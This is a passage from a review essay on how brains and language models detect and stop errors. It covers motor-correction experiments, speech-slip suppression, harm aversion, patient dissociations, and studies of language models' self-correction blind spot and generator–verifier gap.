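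On 9% of the trials with a jump, people in the second group touched the dot's new position, though they had not been told to. They noticed these mistakes and were frustrated by them. Someone who had only reacted too slowly would be expected to touch the screen where the dot had been.

People made the forbidden corrections mainly in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 ms. In movements of 200 to 240 ms, both groups corrected equally often. The instruction began to have an effect at 240 ms, and people could fully obey it in movements longer than about 300 ms. This timing suggests that the corrections were not due to carelessness, which would have produced mistakes in movements of any duration. In terms of the race between going and stopping, the automatic correction reached the hand before the deliberate stop could. This is surprising because stopping seems simpler than working out a new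 direction.

The automatic correction responded only to a change in position. Two further groups saw a green dot and a red dot, which swapped colours when the finger started moving. This moved the green target as far as in the first experiment, but no participant who had been told to stop made a significant number of corrections towards it. Those told to follow the green dot could do so only when they moved more slowly. The fast system therefore did not use the colours' meaning in the task.

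A patient known as I.G. lacked the fast corrections. A stroke had damaged her posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, on both sides, and she had optic ataxia, a difficulty in using vision to guide the hand. When told to stop, she never followed the jumping dot, whereas three healthy people of the same age did so on about 10% of the trials with a jump. She stopped as quickly as they did, in about 260 ms, and could describe the jumps. When told to follow the dot, she could, but mostly slowly. She said she had to work out which way the dot had gone before changing direction, whereas the healthy people found it easier to redirect the hand than to stop it. I.G. is only one patient, but her results suggest that the fast correction uses a separate pathway from those for noticing the jump and deciding to stop.

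The jumping dot does not show whether this pathway uses a prediction, because people could see the new position. *Sensory Prediction of Limb Movement Is Critical for Automatic Online Control* (Priot, Revol and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups whose reaches started in the wrong direction. For one group, the target jumped during an eye movement, so people did not notice. They corrected early and automatically, even when they couldn't see their hand. The other group looked through prisms that displaced their view of the hand before the reach, which gave the brain a false starting point for predicting where the hand would be. The prisms switched off before the hand moved. This group's initial error was about the same size, but they corrected it later and less completely, even with a normal view of the moving hand. Fast correction thus seems to need an accurate prediction of the hand's position.

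Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, found that an automatic process can also undo a strategy that works. People used their wrist to move a cursor towards a target, which was one of eight circles spaced 45° apart in a ring. The computer then rotated the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise. After two misses, the researchers explained the rotation to one group and told them to aim at the next circle clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the target. Their errors immediately fell to nearly zero. But as they kept using the strategy, the cursor ended up further and further from the target, towards the circle they were aiming at.

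Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the drift to a prediction error. When people aimed at the neighbouring circle, the forward model predicted that the cursor would go there. The cursor went to the target instead, as the person wanted, but this was 45° away from the prediction. The motor system adjusted to reduce this difference, and each adjustment moved the cursor further from the target.

Several other results support this explanation. When people stopped using the strategy and aimed straight at the target, they missed by only 19°, so they had already adapted to part of the rotation. After the rotation ended, they missed in the opposite direction for some time. People who aimed at the neighbouring circle without any rotation showed no such after-effect. In interviews afterwards, the participants said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none understood what had caused the errors.

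Taylor and Ivry (2011) turned the explanation into a mathematical model in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*. In a simple version, each movement removes a fixed share of the remaining prediction error. If the share is 2%, the first movement with the strategy shifts the next one by 0.9°, which is 2% of 45°. After 30 movements, the cursor misses the target by about 20°. If the person never changes the strategy, the cursor keeps drifting until it lands on the neighbouring circle, 45° from the target, where the prediction error is zero.

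In their own experiment, which continued for 320 movements, the drift stayed far below 45° because people eventually offset the growing errors by changing where they aimed. The drift was largest when the neighbouring circles remained on the screen, smaller when they vanished at the start of the movement, and smallest when they were absent. This fits the model, since people without a visible point to aim at have a less definite prediction of where the cursor will go.

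Researchers still disagree about what drives the automatic learning. Mazzoni and Krakauer found that it began equally fast with and without the strategy, as if the two were independent. But *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* describes an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced automatic learning. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that strategy use and automatic learning both respond to errors in the task and compete with each other. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* emphasises the felt position of the hand.

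Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that the automatic process still levelled off when people trained for five days. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* reports that delaying feedback by 1.5 seconds almost abolishes this type of recalibration.

The drift suggests that making a prediction more powerful could make a brake worse if the result is compared with the wrong goal. On Mazzoni and Krakauer's account, the prediction concerned the right movement and strongly affected later ones. It still made performance worse, because the motor system compared the result with the point where the person aimed instead of the target they wanted to hit. If the prediction had affected later movements more strongly, the cursor would have drifted faster.

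### Cancelling a movement before it starts

The estimate of about 200 ms for the commitment point comes from a game against a computer, described in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016). The experiment relied on the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that starts more than a second before a spontaneous movement. A light turned green, and after two seconds people could press a pedal with one foot whenever they liked, unless the light had turned red. In the first round, it turned red at random times. The computer then learned to recognise each person's readiness potential, and in two later rounds it turned the light red when it detected one. The analysis covers ten people and excludes two others in whom the computer could not reliably detect the signal.

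| What happened | Random red lights | Red lights triggered by the EEG (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% and 30.8% |
| The person pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% and 22.8% |
| The person began to move but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% and 16.3% |
| The light turned red and the person did not move | 30.1% | 33.5% and 30.0% |

Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active, which was on average about 300 ms before the pedal went down. People hardly ever moved if the light had turned red more than 200 ms before the muscle would have become active. If it turned red later, they began to move but could often still stop before pressing the pedal. When a red light failed to prevent a press, it had usually come on after the muscle was already active.

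The trials without any movement are ambiguous because the person may have cancelled a movement or the computer may have raised a false alarm. To distinguish these cases, the researchers hid the red light on 40% of the trials in the later rounds and only recorded when it would have appeared. On many of these trials, the computer detected the movement more than 200 ms before it began. When the light was visible, a movement almost never followed such an early detection, which suggests that people had cancelled it. The researchers also looked in the EEG for a second sign of preparation, which has a different source in the brain. A classifier found this sign before 59% of the ambiguous red lights, compared with 50.5% of the random ones. People therefore probably cancelled a movement on some of the ambiguous trials, but the difference is small, so many of the others may have been false alarms.

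The limit of 200 ms is about as long as people usually take to respond to a stop signal. Nerve signals take only 25 to 30 ms to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, so travel time cannot explain most of the limit. A warning that arises inside the brain might act faster, because the person would not have to see and interpret a light, or more slowly, if the brain first had to work out what was wrong.

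People can still stop a movement for a while after it has begun. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reviews evidence that muscles can become active even on trials where people successfully stop, and reports a similar pattern in the force on a sensor. A full movement followed only if the force dropped below a certain level. This suggests at least two deadlines, one for preventing any muscle activity and a later one for preventing the act itself. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that machines that act on a person's brain signals should not trigger critical actions from the readiness potential. This would save time but take away the person's chance to reconsider.

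### Slips of the tongue caught before speech

In an experiment described by Maidhof and colleagues, Möller and colleagues (2007) showed people word pairs such as "ball doze" and "bash door", followed by a pair with the initial sounds reversed, such as "darn bore". This sequence makes people likely to say "barn door" by mistake. The EEG was more negative before such slips than before correct speech. But the word pairs made two ways of speaking compete, so the signal may reflect an attempt to resolve that conflict rather than the detection of a coming error. The researchers also did not establish exactly when people began to speak.

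In *Covert Formulation and Editing of Anomalies in Speech Production* (1982), Motley, Camden and Baars had already used a comparison that helps with the problem of conflict. Swapping the initial sounds would turn some of their word pairs into harmless phrases and others into rude ones, as "tool kits" turns into "cool tits". Speakers are prone to swap the sounds in both types, so the competition between two ways of speaking should be similar. People made fewer rude slips than harmless ones. When they avoided a slip, they still showed a stronger sweat response, a sign of arousal, if the slip would have been rude. Motley and his co-workers concluded that speakers had formed the rude phrase internally and replaced it before saying it aloud.

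Brain recordings fit this interpretation. *When the Brain Tames the Tongue* (Severens, Janssens and colleagues, 2011) examined EEG from trials where people spoke correctly, and found a difference between word pairs that could have produced a taboo phrase and pairs that could not. *Functional Mechanisms Involved in the Internal Inhibition of Taboo Words* (Severens, Kühn and colleagues, 2012) used brain imaging and found more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus when people avoided a taboo slip. This region at the side of the frontal lobe is also active when people stop a movement in response to an external signal.

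These experiments come closer than the piano study to showing a brake that depends on content, because the brain's response varies with what the unspoken phrase would mean. But people may instead notice the rude phrase while reading the words, without preparing to say it. The sweat response does not rule this out, because it takes a second or more to develop, which is too slow to show whether the arousal began before or after the person chose what to say. Activity in a region associated with stopping is better evidence that people held something back, but the same region also responds to events that grab attention, as a rude phrase does.

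### Aversion to harming others

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) studied how the body reacts when people pretend to do harm. Participants performed acts such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face, hitting a false leg with a hammer and smashing a baby doll against a table. Although they knew that nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The narrowing was greater than in people who watched someone else perform the acts or who made harmless movements requiring similar effort.

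The participants expected no real injury, so that expectation cannot explain their reaction. They may have been averse to the action itself, such as the feeling of pointing a gun at a face, because they had associated such actions with harm all their lives. Or they may have automatically imagined the injury. The spectators could have imagined it too but reacted less, which favours the first explanation, although performing an act may make its result easier to picture. The experiment does not measure how well the aversion prevents harmful actions, since the participants had no reason to refuse and performed the acts.

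In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upsetting they would find harmless actions that resemble violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how upsetting they would find the sight of someone suffering. People who found the actions more upsetting were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several others. Distress at the sight of suffering predicted this condemnation less well. These are judgments about imagined cases, and people may behave differently when they have to act.

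An aversion to certain actions can work quickly because it does not require predicting what will happen this time. But it will also respond to a fake gun, and it may not respond when an ordinary movement causes harm, such as the click that confirms the spa booking.

Rats can learn to avoid an ordinary movement that harms another rat. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that gave equal amounts of food. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also delivered an electric shock to the feet of a neighboring rat. On average, the rats then pressed that lever less, though individuals differed considerably. The effect occurred whether or not the rats knew each other, and it was stronger in rats that had received shocks themselves.

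The rats' restraint depended on how much food they had to give up. They still reduced their use of the harmful lever when it gave twice as much food as the other one, but not when it gave three times as much. We would expect this if the aversion competes with the reward and the stronger influence determines the choice. The rats that kept pressing for triple the food may have predicted the shock just as accurately as before.

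Since pressing a lever is not unpleasant in itself, the rats must have learned the aversion from what happened to their neighbours. A rat may predict that pressing the lever will shock its neighbour, or the lever itself may have become unpleasant through repeated pairing with the neighbour's distress. Researchers could test this by letting the rat observe, without pressing the lever, that it no longer causes shocks. A rat that relied on predicting the outcome should then return to the lever at once, while a rat that found the lever itself unpleasant should keep avoiding it until it had pressed it several times without any distress next door. In either case, the rat may be avoiding its own discomfort at the neighbour's squeals rather than harm to the neighbour.

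Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the front of the brain. The rats then avoided the harmful lever less, although they could still adjust their behaviour flexibly in other respects. Unlike an EEG recording, this shows that activity in the region contributes to the restraint, but it doesn't show how. The same research group had found that rats need this region to react to another rat's distress. Without it, a rat might fail to foresee the shock, or might foresee it but no longer be troubled by it.

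## Patients in whom prediction, detection and correction come apart

Unlike a rat, a person with brain damage can judge their own movements and say what they noticed. This helps researchers tell a missing prediction from one that had no effect. Some patients detect their errors without correcting them. Others learn from errors they could not correct smoothly at the time.

### How brain damage can separate two abilities

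Patients with damage to one part of the brain might do badly at task A but normally at task B because only A depends on that part. But A might also just be harder, in which case almost any brain damage would affect it first. A double dissociation, in which another group of patients does normally at A but badly at B, makes this second explanation unlikely. A can't be both harder and easier than B, so the two tasks probably rely on mechanisms that are at least partly separate.

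The inference has several weak points. Suitable patients are rare, and failing to find a deficit in a group of six or seven people is weak evidence that there is none. Strokes and degenerative diseases seldom damage only the region under study. Patients may also have had years to compensate, which can hide a deficit. Finally, one mechanism may serve both tasks through different connections, and each disease may damage only one of those connections.

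### Correcting a movement and learning from it

Huntington's disease is an inherited condition that damages the basal ganglia and causes involuntary movements. In cerebellar degeneration, the cerebellum gradually wastes away. Smith and Shadmehr (2005), in *Intact Ability to Learn Internal Models of Arm Dynamics in Huntington's Disease*, reported that these two groups of patients show a double dissociation between correcting a movement that is under way and adjusting the next one.

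Their research group had studied corrections in an earlier experiment. Eleven people with symptoms of Huntington's disease, 16 who carried the gene but had no symptoms yet, and a group of healthy people made quick 10 cm reaches while holding a light robot arm. The researchers measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is low in smooth movements. The patients' jerk was close to normal until 200 to 300 ms into the movement, then rose. By the end, their squared jerk was 10 to 30 times the healthy level. Most patients started in the right direction, although as a group their aim varied more than usual.

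The movements went wrong at about the time that corrections based on sight and on the feeling of the arm begin. Faulty corrections could therefore explain the jerk, but so could trouble slowing the arm down. To tell these apart, the researchers tested whether the end of a movement depended on errors near its beginning. A normal reach is fastest about halfway to the target, so they used the distance between the halfway point and the point of top speed as a rough measure of early error. Early errors were about equally large in all groups, but in patients and gene carriers, jerk at the end rose more steeply with the size of the early error, which a general difficulty in stopping would not explain.

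The researchers then introduced errors by using the robot arm to push the hand for 70 ms on a quarter of the reaches, sometimes moving it as much as 5 cm off course. Healthy people corrected smoothly, but some corrections by people with Huntington's disease overshot by a long way. One correction took the hand back past its starting point before it turned towards the target. Six people with cerebellar damage moved less smoothly than healthy people even without a push, but a push made their movements worse by roughly the same amount as it did for healthy people.

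In the 2005 experiment, Smith and Shadmehr changed the forces acting on the arm and measured how an error on one reach affected the motor command that started the next. People with Huntington's disease adjusted this command in response to the last error about as much as healthy people did, and they had no significant difficulty learning to move under the new forces. The cerebellar patients' commands changed by a normal amount from one reach to the next, but the changes were unrelated to the last error, and these patients learned very poorly.

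The brain therefore seems to use an error in two ways that disease can damage separately. It is less clear what has failed in Huntington's disease. Information about the error must reach the brain, because the next movement benefits from it. But it could arrive too late to correct the current movement, or arrive in time and have the wrong effect on it. The research group suggested another possibility, that the basal ganglia help predict the state of the arm to make up for slow feedback. Losing this prediction would explain why some of the patients overshot. The evidence for this role was indirect, since it came from neurons in the basal ganglia that predict rewards.

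Most researchers place the forward model in the cerebellum instead, and the experiment by Miall and colleagues supports this. If they are right, cerebellar patients should correct badly after a push. The experiment with these patients may have missed such a deficit, because it compared each patient's disturbed movements with their undisturbed ones, which already overshot. The evidence that these patients correct normally is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do not learn. It is also unclear whether the random changes in their movements are attempts to correct made without information about the direction of the error, or just ordinary variation.

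The groups were small, and the experiment with pushes included only five people with symptoms of Huntington's disease. The disease also weakens the cortex's responses to touch and movement, so the basal ganglia may not be responsible for the whole deficit. But many of the gene carriers already ended their movements jerkily, some more than seven years before the disease was expected to start, so the deficit can't be just a by-product of advanced illness.

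Cerebellar patients might be able to compensate for poor automatic learning by deliberately aiming away from the target. Tsay, Schuck and Ivry (2022) tested this in *Cerebellar Degeneration Impairs Strategy Discovery but Not Strategy Recall* with 16 patients and 16 healthy people. They rotated the path of a cursor by 60° and showed its position only 800 ms after each reach, a delay that prevents automatic learning. In the first 20 reaches, healthy people shifted their aim by about 25° on average, and patients by about 7°. By the last 20 reaches, the two groups no longer differed significantly. When the rotation returned after a break, the patients used the strategy again as readily as the healthy people did.

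The patients could therefore act on a solution once they had it, but were slow to find one. So cerebellar degeneration affects more than automatic recalibration, although damage outside the cerebellum may contribute. Five of the patients had a form of the disease that often affects other parts of the brain, and five had mild cognitive impairment.

### Recognising errors without using them

Konow and Pribram (1970), in *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex*, described a patient with frontal lobe damage who recognised errors but did not use them to correct the performance. The patient also failed to carry out instructions with several parts, whether spoken or demonstrated with a model, despite understanding them.

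The case shows that a person can recognise an error and still not correct it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the patient also had more general brain damage. It is also a single dissociation, so correcting an error may simply be harder than recognising one.

*Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test* summarises the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's broader theory of such behaviour. In Luria's view, patients with frontal damage may still perceive, think, make individual movements and even have a plan, but the plan no longer regulates what they do. He liked to test this by asking patients to build a large cube from 27 small ones so that only painted surfaces were visible. In his account, patients with frontal damage tend to act impulsively on such tasks, without first working out what needs doing.

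Apraxia, a loss of skilled action without paralysis, gives clearer examples of an ability that works in one situation and fails in another. *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia* (Canzano, Scandola and colleagues, 2016) describes how patients may wave goodbye when they leave but be unable to make the same gesture when an examiner asks for it. It also mentions a patient who could not perform certain gestures in response to spoken or visual commands but could do so once he held the tool. In such cases the brain can still produce the movement, but the request doesn't trigger it. An intact prediction could similarly fail to stop an action, although these patients' difficulty is in starting one.

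### Noticing errors without the early signal

At about the moment a person presses a wrong key, the EEG over the front and middle of the scalp becomes more negative. Psychologists call this the error-related negativity. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people need this early signal to notice their errors. The study compared seven men with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring areas with seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men. Everyone pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, while ignoring two other arrows above and below it. After each response, they said whether it was correct or wrong.

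In the comparison groups, the EEG was about 10 microvolts more negative for errors than for correct responses. In the patients, the difference was less than 2 microvolts. Yet the patients judged their responses about as well as the comparison groups did. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect judgment, the patients scored 98 and the other groups scored 98 and 99. The patients also corrected about as many errors of their own accord. A later EEG signal, 200 to 400 ms after the response, did not differ significantly between the groups.

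The early negativity was about as large as normal when the patients made an error, but it also appeared when they responded correctly. It therefore carried little information about whether a response was wrong.

Maier and colleagues suggest that people can also notice errors because the brain continues to process the arrow after the key press. If this processing comes to favour the other response, the person concludes that the first one was wrong. This resembles Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) describes a more general process in which evidence of an error builds up during and after the action. This evidence can come from the motor command, the senses, or bodily changes, such as in heart rate. If one source fails, the others may be enough for the person to notice the error.

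The task may also have been too easy to reveal a small loss. Klein and colleagues report that healthy people usually notice at least 90% of their errors in tasks of this kind. They also review experiments with blurred or briefly shown images, in which the early signal was weaker when people failed to notice an error. But a poor view of the image could weaken both the signal and the person's judgment, so these experiments do not show that one depends on the other.

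After an error, people in the comparison groups made fewer errors on the next trial, by about 3.5 percentage points, while the patients made slightly more. All three groups slowed down after errors, so the patients became more cautious but not more accurate. Maier and colleagues conclude that the early signal helps people adjust their later behaviour. However, this comparison included only six patients, and the damage may have affected the signal and the adjustment separately. Both the early signal and the later one came too late to prevent the wrong key press.

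### Monitoring one's own speech

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. Some people with aphasia notice errors in other people's speech but miss their own, a pattern that also occurs in language models. Others understand speech poorly but still catch their own errors. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this double dissociation.

Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends the view that people check their speech with the same system they use to understand others. They can apply it to inner speech before they speak. Speakers sometimes interrupt themselves only 100 to 150 ms after an error, too soon to have heard it. They also detect errors when noise masks their voice, and in one experiment they did so faster with the noise than without it.

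Roelofs argues that even if people monitor their own speech through comprehension, a patient could understand others well and still miss their own errors. In this account, inner speech reaches the comprehension system through a direct connection from the system that produces speech, whereas other people's speech arrives through the ears, so brain damage could affect one input and spare the other. Self-monitoring also requires the speaker to compare the word they understood with the word they intended, and this comparison could fail separately. If Roelofs is right, a double dissociation between understanding others and monitoring oneself can arise even though both abilities share a central mechanism.

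The rival account places the check within speech production. When a person names a picture of a cat, related words such as "dog" also become partly active. Conflict is low if "cat" has an activation of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, but high if the values are 0.50 and 0.45, in which case the system treats the choice as a probable error. This check does not need comprehension, which would explain how people who understand speech poorly can catch their own errors. It has the same weakness as first-order confidence, because it can detect when two words have similar activation but misses an error when the wrong word is much more active than the others.

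Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, argues that checking a word by comparison is problematic because it requires a separate copy of the correct word. If the speaker's brain already has the correct word in the same form, it is unclear why the speaker did not say it. She also cites a study by Schuchard and colleagues in which people with aphasia sometimes rejected a word they had just said without offering another. They did this more often after errors of meaning (38%) than after errors of sound (8%), and they rejected words faster than they repaired them. People can thus tell that a word is wrong before they have found the right one.

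Nozari doubts that any single mechanism can do all the monitoring. Some patients catch errors of meaning better than errors of sound, or the reverse, which suggests that the brain checks speech at several stages. She thinks that conflict is a suitable signal for choosing words, and that predictions of sound and mouth sensations help control articulation. Deliberate listening can show whether a remark suits the audience.

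According to a model that Roelofs describes, people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting, may rely entirely on checking their words before they speak. Their silent repairs may be part of the reason they speak so haltingly. Detecting errors after speaking can still help in the long run. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* cites evidence that patients who detect their errors benefit more from therapy.

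### Choosing from decks known to be bad

Some people keep making choices they can correctly describe as bad. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues studied this in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes (*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, 1997). These patients often make poor decisions in daily life, although their intelligence is largely intact.

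In the experiment, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. On average, ten cards from a $100 deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. Players aren't told which decks lose money and have to work it out as they draw.

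*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks before they could explain why. The patients did not develop this sweat response and kept choosing badly, even though several of them worked out which decks were bad. The researchers explain this by the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that emotional signals, originally from the body, become attached to predicted outcomes and help steer decisions. Without these signals, knowing that a deck is bad may not be enough to stop a person from choosing it.

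Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned the claim that healthy players make good choices before they know why. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. At every point, most students could identify one of the decks that had paid best so far. Almost all who chose well could give estimates of wins and losses that justified their choice. The original experiment had asked only open questions, such as what the players knew about the game, and such questions can miss much of what people know.

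The meaning of the sweat response is also in doubt. In the original game, the bad decks had the more variable outcomes. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks varied more, and people sweated more before choosing the good ones, so the response may reflect uncertainty. Bechara and his co-workers replied that the sweating could reflect a positive emotion in the changed game and a negative one in the original. If so, sweating alone does not distinguish good choices from bad ones, and a brake would need another signal to tell them apart.

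Maia and McClelland also proposed another explanation for the patients' choices, which is that they may find it hard to abandon an early preference. The $100 decks look good at first, and one of them gives nine wins in a row before a loss of $1,250. Fellows and Farah changed the order of the cards to remove this early advantage, and similar patients then played about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned which of two pictures to touch. When the rule reversed, they could report the change but did not adapt their responses.

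Bechara and colleagues (2005) replied that people need a stop signal to abandon a rewarded choice, and that this signal is emotional. They also noted that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a version of the game where the punishment comes first and the reward later. The patients still chose badly, so the attraction of an immediate reward can't fully explain their behaviour.

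Both sides accept that some patients know which choice is bad and make it anyway, but they disagree about whether these patients lack an emotional signal or cannot overcome an old preference. The location of the damage does not settle this. In a later reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that this region contains nearly a dozen areas and that such injuries usually damage several of them, so the patients may have lost the sweat response and the ability to change their choices for separate reasons. Poor play is also not specific to this region, since *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists similar results after damage to three other parts of the brain.

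It is also unclear whether the patients were thinking of what they knew when they chose a card. They stated this knowledge in answer to questions, and Maia and McClelland note that players may work out their estimates only when asked. Patients in the reversal task may likewise have recognised the new rule when they described it, but not recalled it when they touched the picture.

### Which requirement each case breaks

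Most of these patients had trouble with errors they had already begun or completed, so the four requirements for a brake apply to them only by analogy. The gambling task is the exception, because it concerns the outcome of a choice not yet made. The last column gives the most plausible fault, though in several cases the evidence fits more than one.

| Case | What still works | What fails | Requirement broken |
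|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | Learning from the last error | Smooth correction during the movement | Arriving in time, or connection to the action |
| Cerebellar degeneration | Correction after a push, at least in part | Matching the next movement to the last error | Being about the right thing, or connection to learning |
| Frontal damage (Konow and Pribram) | Recognising errors | Using them to correct performance | Connection to the action |
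| Damage to the front of the anterior cingulate cortex (Maier and colleagues) | Reporting errors afterwards | An early signal that separates errors from correct responses | Being about the right thing |
| Aphasia with unnoticed errors | Noticing errors in other people's speech | Noticing one's own | Presence of the signal |
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Saying which decks are bad, in some patients | Avoiding those decks | Connection to the action, if the knowledge is present at the moment of choice |

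## Language models tested on producing and on checking

Language models, like some people with aphasia, can miss errors in their own output that they would notice in someone else's. Researchers study this by having the same model answer a question and, in a separate run, judge an answer. These experiments need only the model's output, so they also work on commercial models whose internal activity outsiders cannot read.

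Early results were mixed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had models estimate the probability that their own answer was true. The first estimates mostly stayed near 50%, so the researchers also showed the model five of its other attempts. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that models can recognise many of their own false claims. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, but in a new session it answered that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Yet models often did worse after reviewing their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two rounds of review lowered GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems from 95.5% to 89%.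 Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot produce

Davidson and colleagues studied when the generator–verifier gap appears during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could supply each fact, accept it when shown it, and reject a false version.

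All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could check facts well above chance while producing almost none. More training usually closed the gap, although in one of the smallest models it never closed. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models forgot how to produce the old facts much faster than how to recognise them.

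In the last phase, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models began to produce the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A brake that relied on this kind of check would let outdated answers through.

Commercial models went through similar stages, depending on how much people had written about a subject. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. Guessing would be right half of the time when checking a score, but almost never when producing one. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, checking reaches 68%, still above the figure of about 50% for producing scores. More reasoning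 did not eliminate the difference.

### The self-correction blind spot

Researchers supplied the false statements in these experiments, but a brake has to judge what the model itself is producing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether it matters who appears to have made an error. The same error was placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply.

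Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The blind spot appeared with errors as simple as "1 + 1 = 3" as well as in longer calculations. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

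Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct most of these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, which think at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. However, every item in the test contains an error, so the test does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

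Tsui had also inserted the errors himself, rather than using ones the models had made. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They could have caught that share in their own output, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The 64.5% therefore applies to inserted errors and does not estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook errors they could fix.

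Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried more ways of presenting the same error. They put a false claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check that reasoning. Then they repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination included only 30 problems. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning hardly helped, and neither did warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

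For a brake, whether the model acts on the error matters more than whether it names it, and the results on this conflict. In one test, models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so moving the claim made little difference to their final answers. In another, on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim in 83% of runs when the claim appeared in its own reasoning. When the claim came from outside, the model adopted it in at most 3.3% of runs, but a single instruction to treat the memory as true raised that rate to 70%.

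### Two theories of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's activity that each new token makes larger or smaller. If every token enlarges the disturbance by 5%, it is 2.7 times as large after 20 tokens. If every token shrinks it by 5%, about a third remains. The overall growth factor for the most persistent kind of disturbance is called the spectral radius, ρ. In their theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then also distorts the activity the model would need to detect it. A word such as "Wait" gives the activity a push of relative size κ, between 0 and 1, and starts a correction if

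κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They report that the theory predicted the blind spots of four models with a typical error of about 3%.

The formula for "Wait" does not work, though. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word would exceed it. The threshold is above zero only when ρ is below 1, and then, under the theory, there is no blind spot to remove. The formula therefore can't explain why "Wait" helps more than other words. The proof also treats an outside error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its activity, but in Tsui's test both errors were text that he had inserted.

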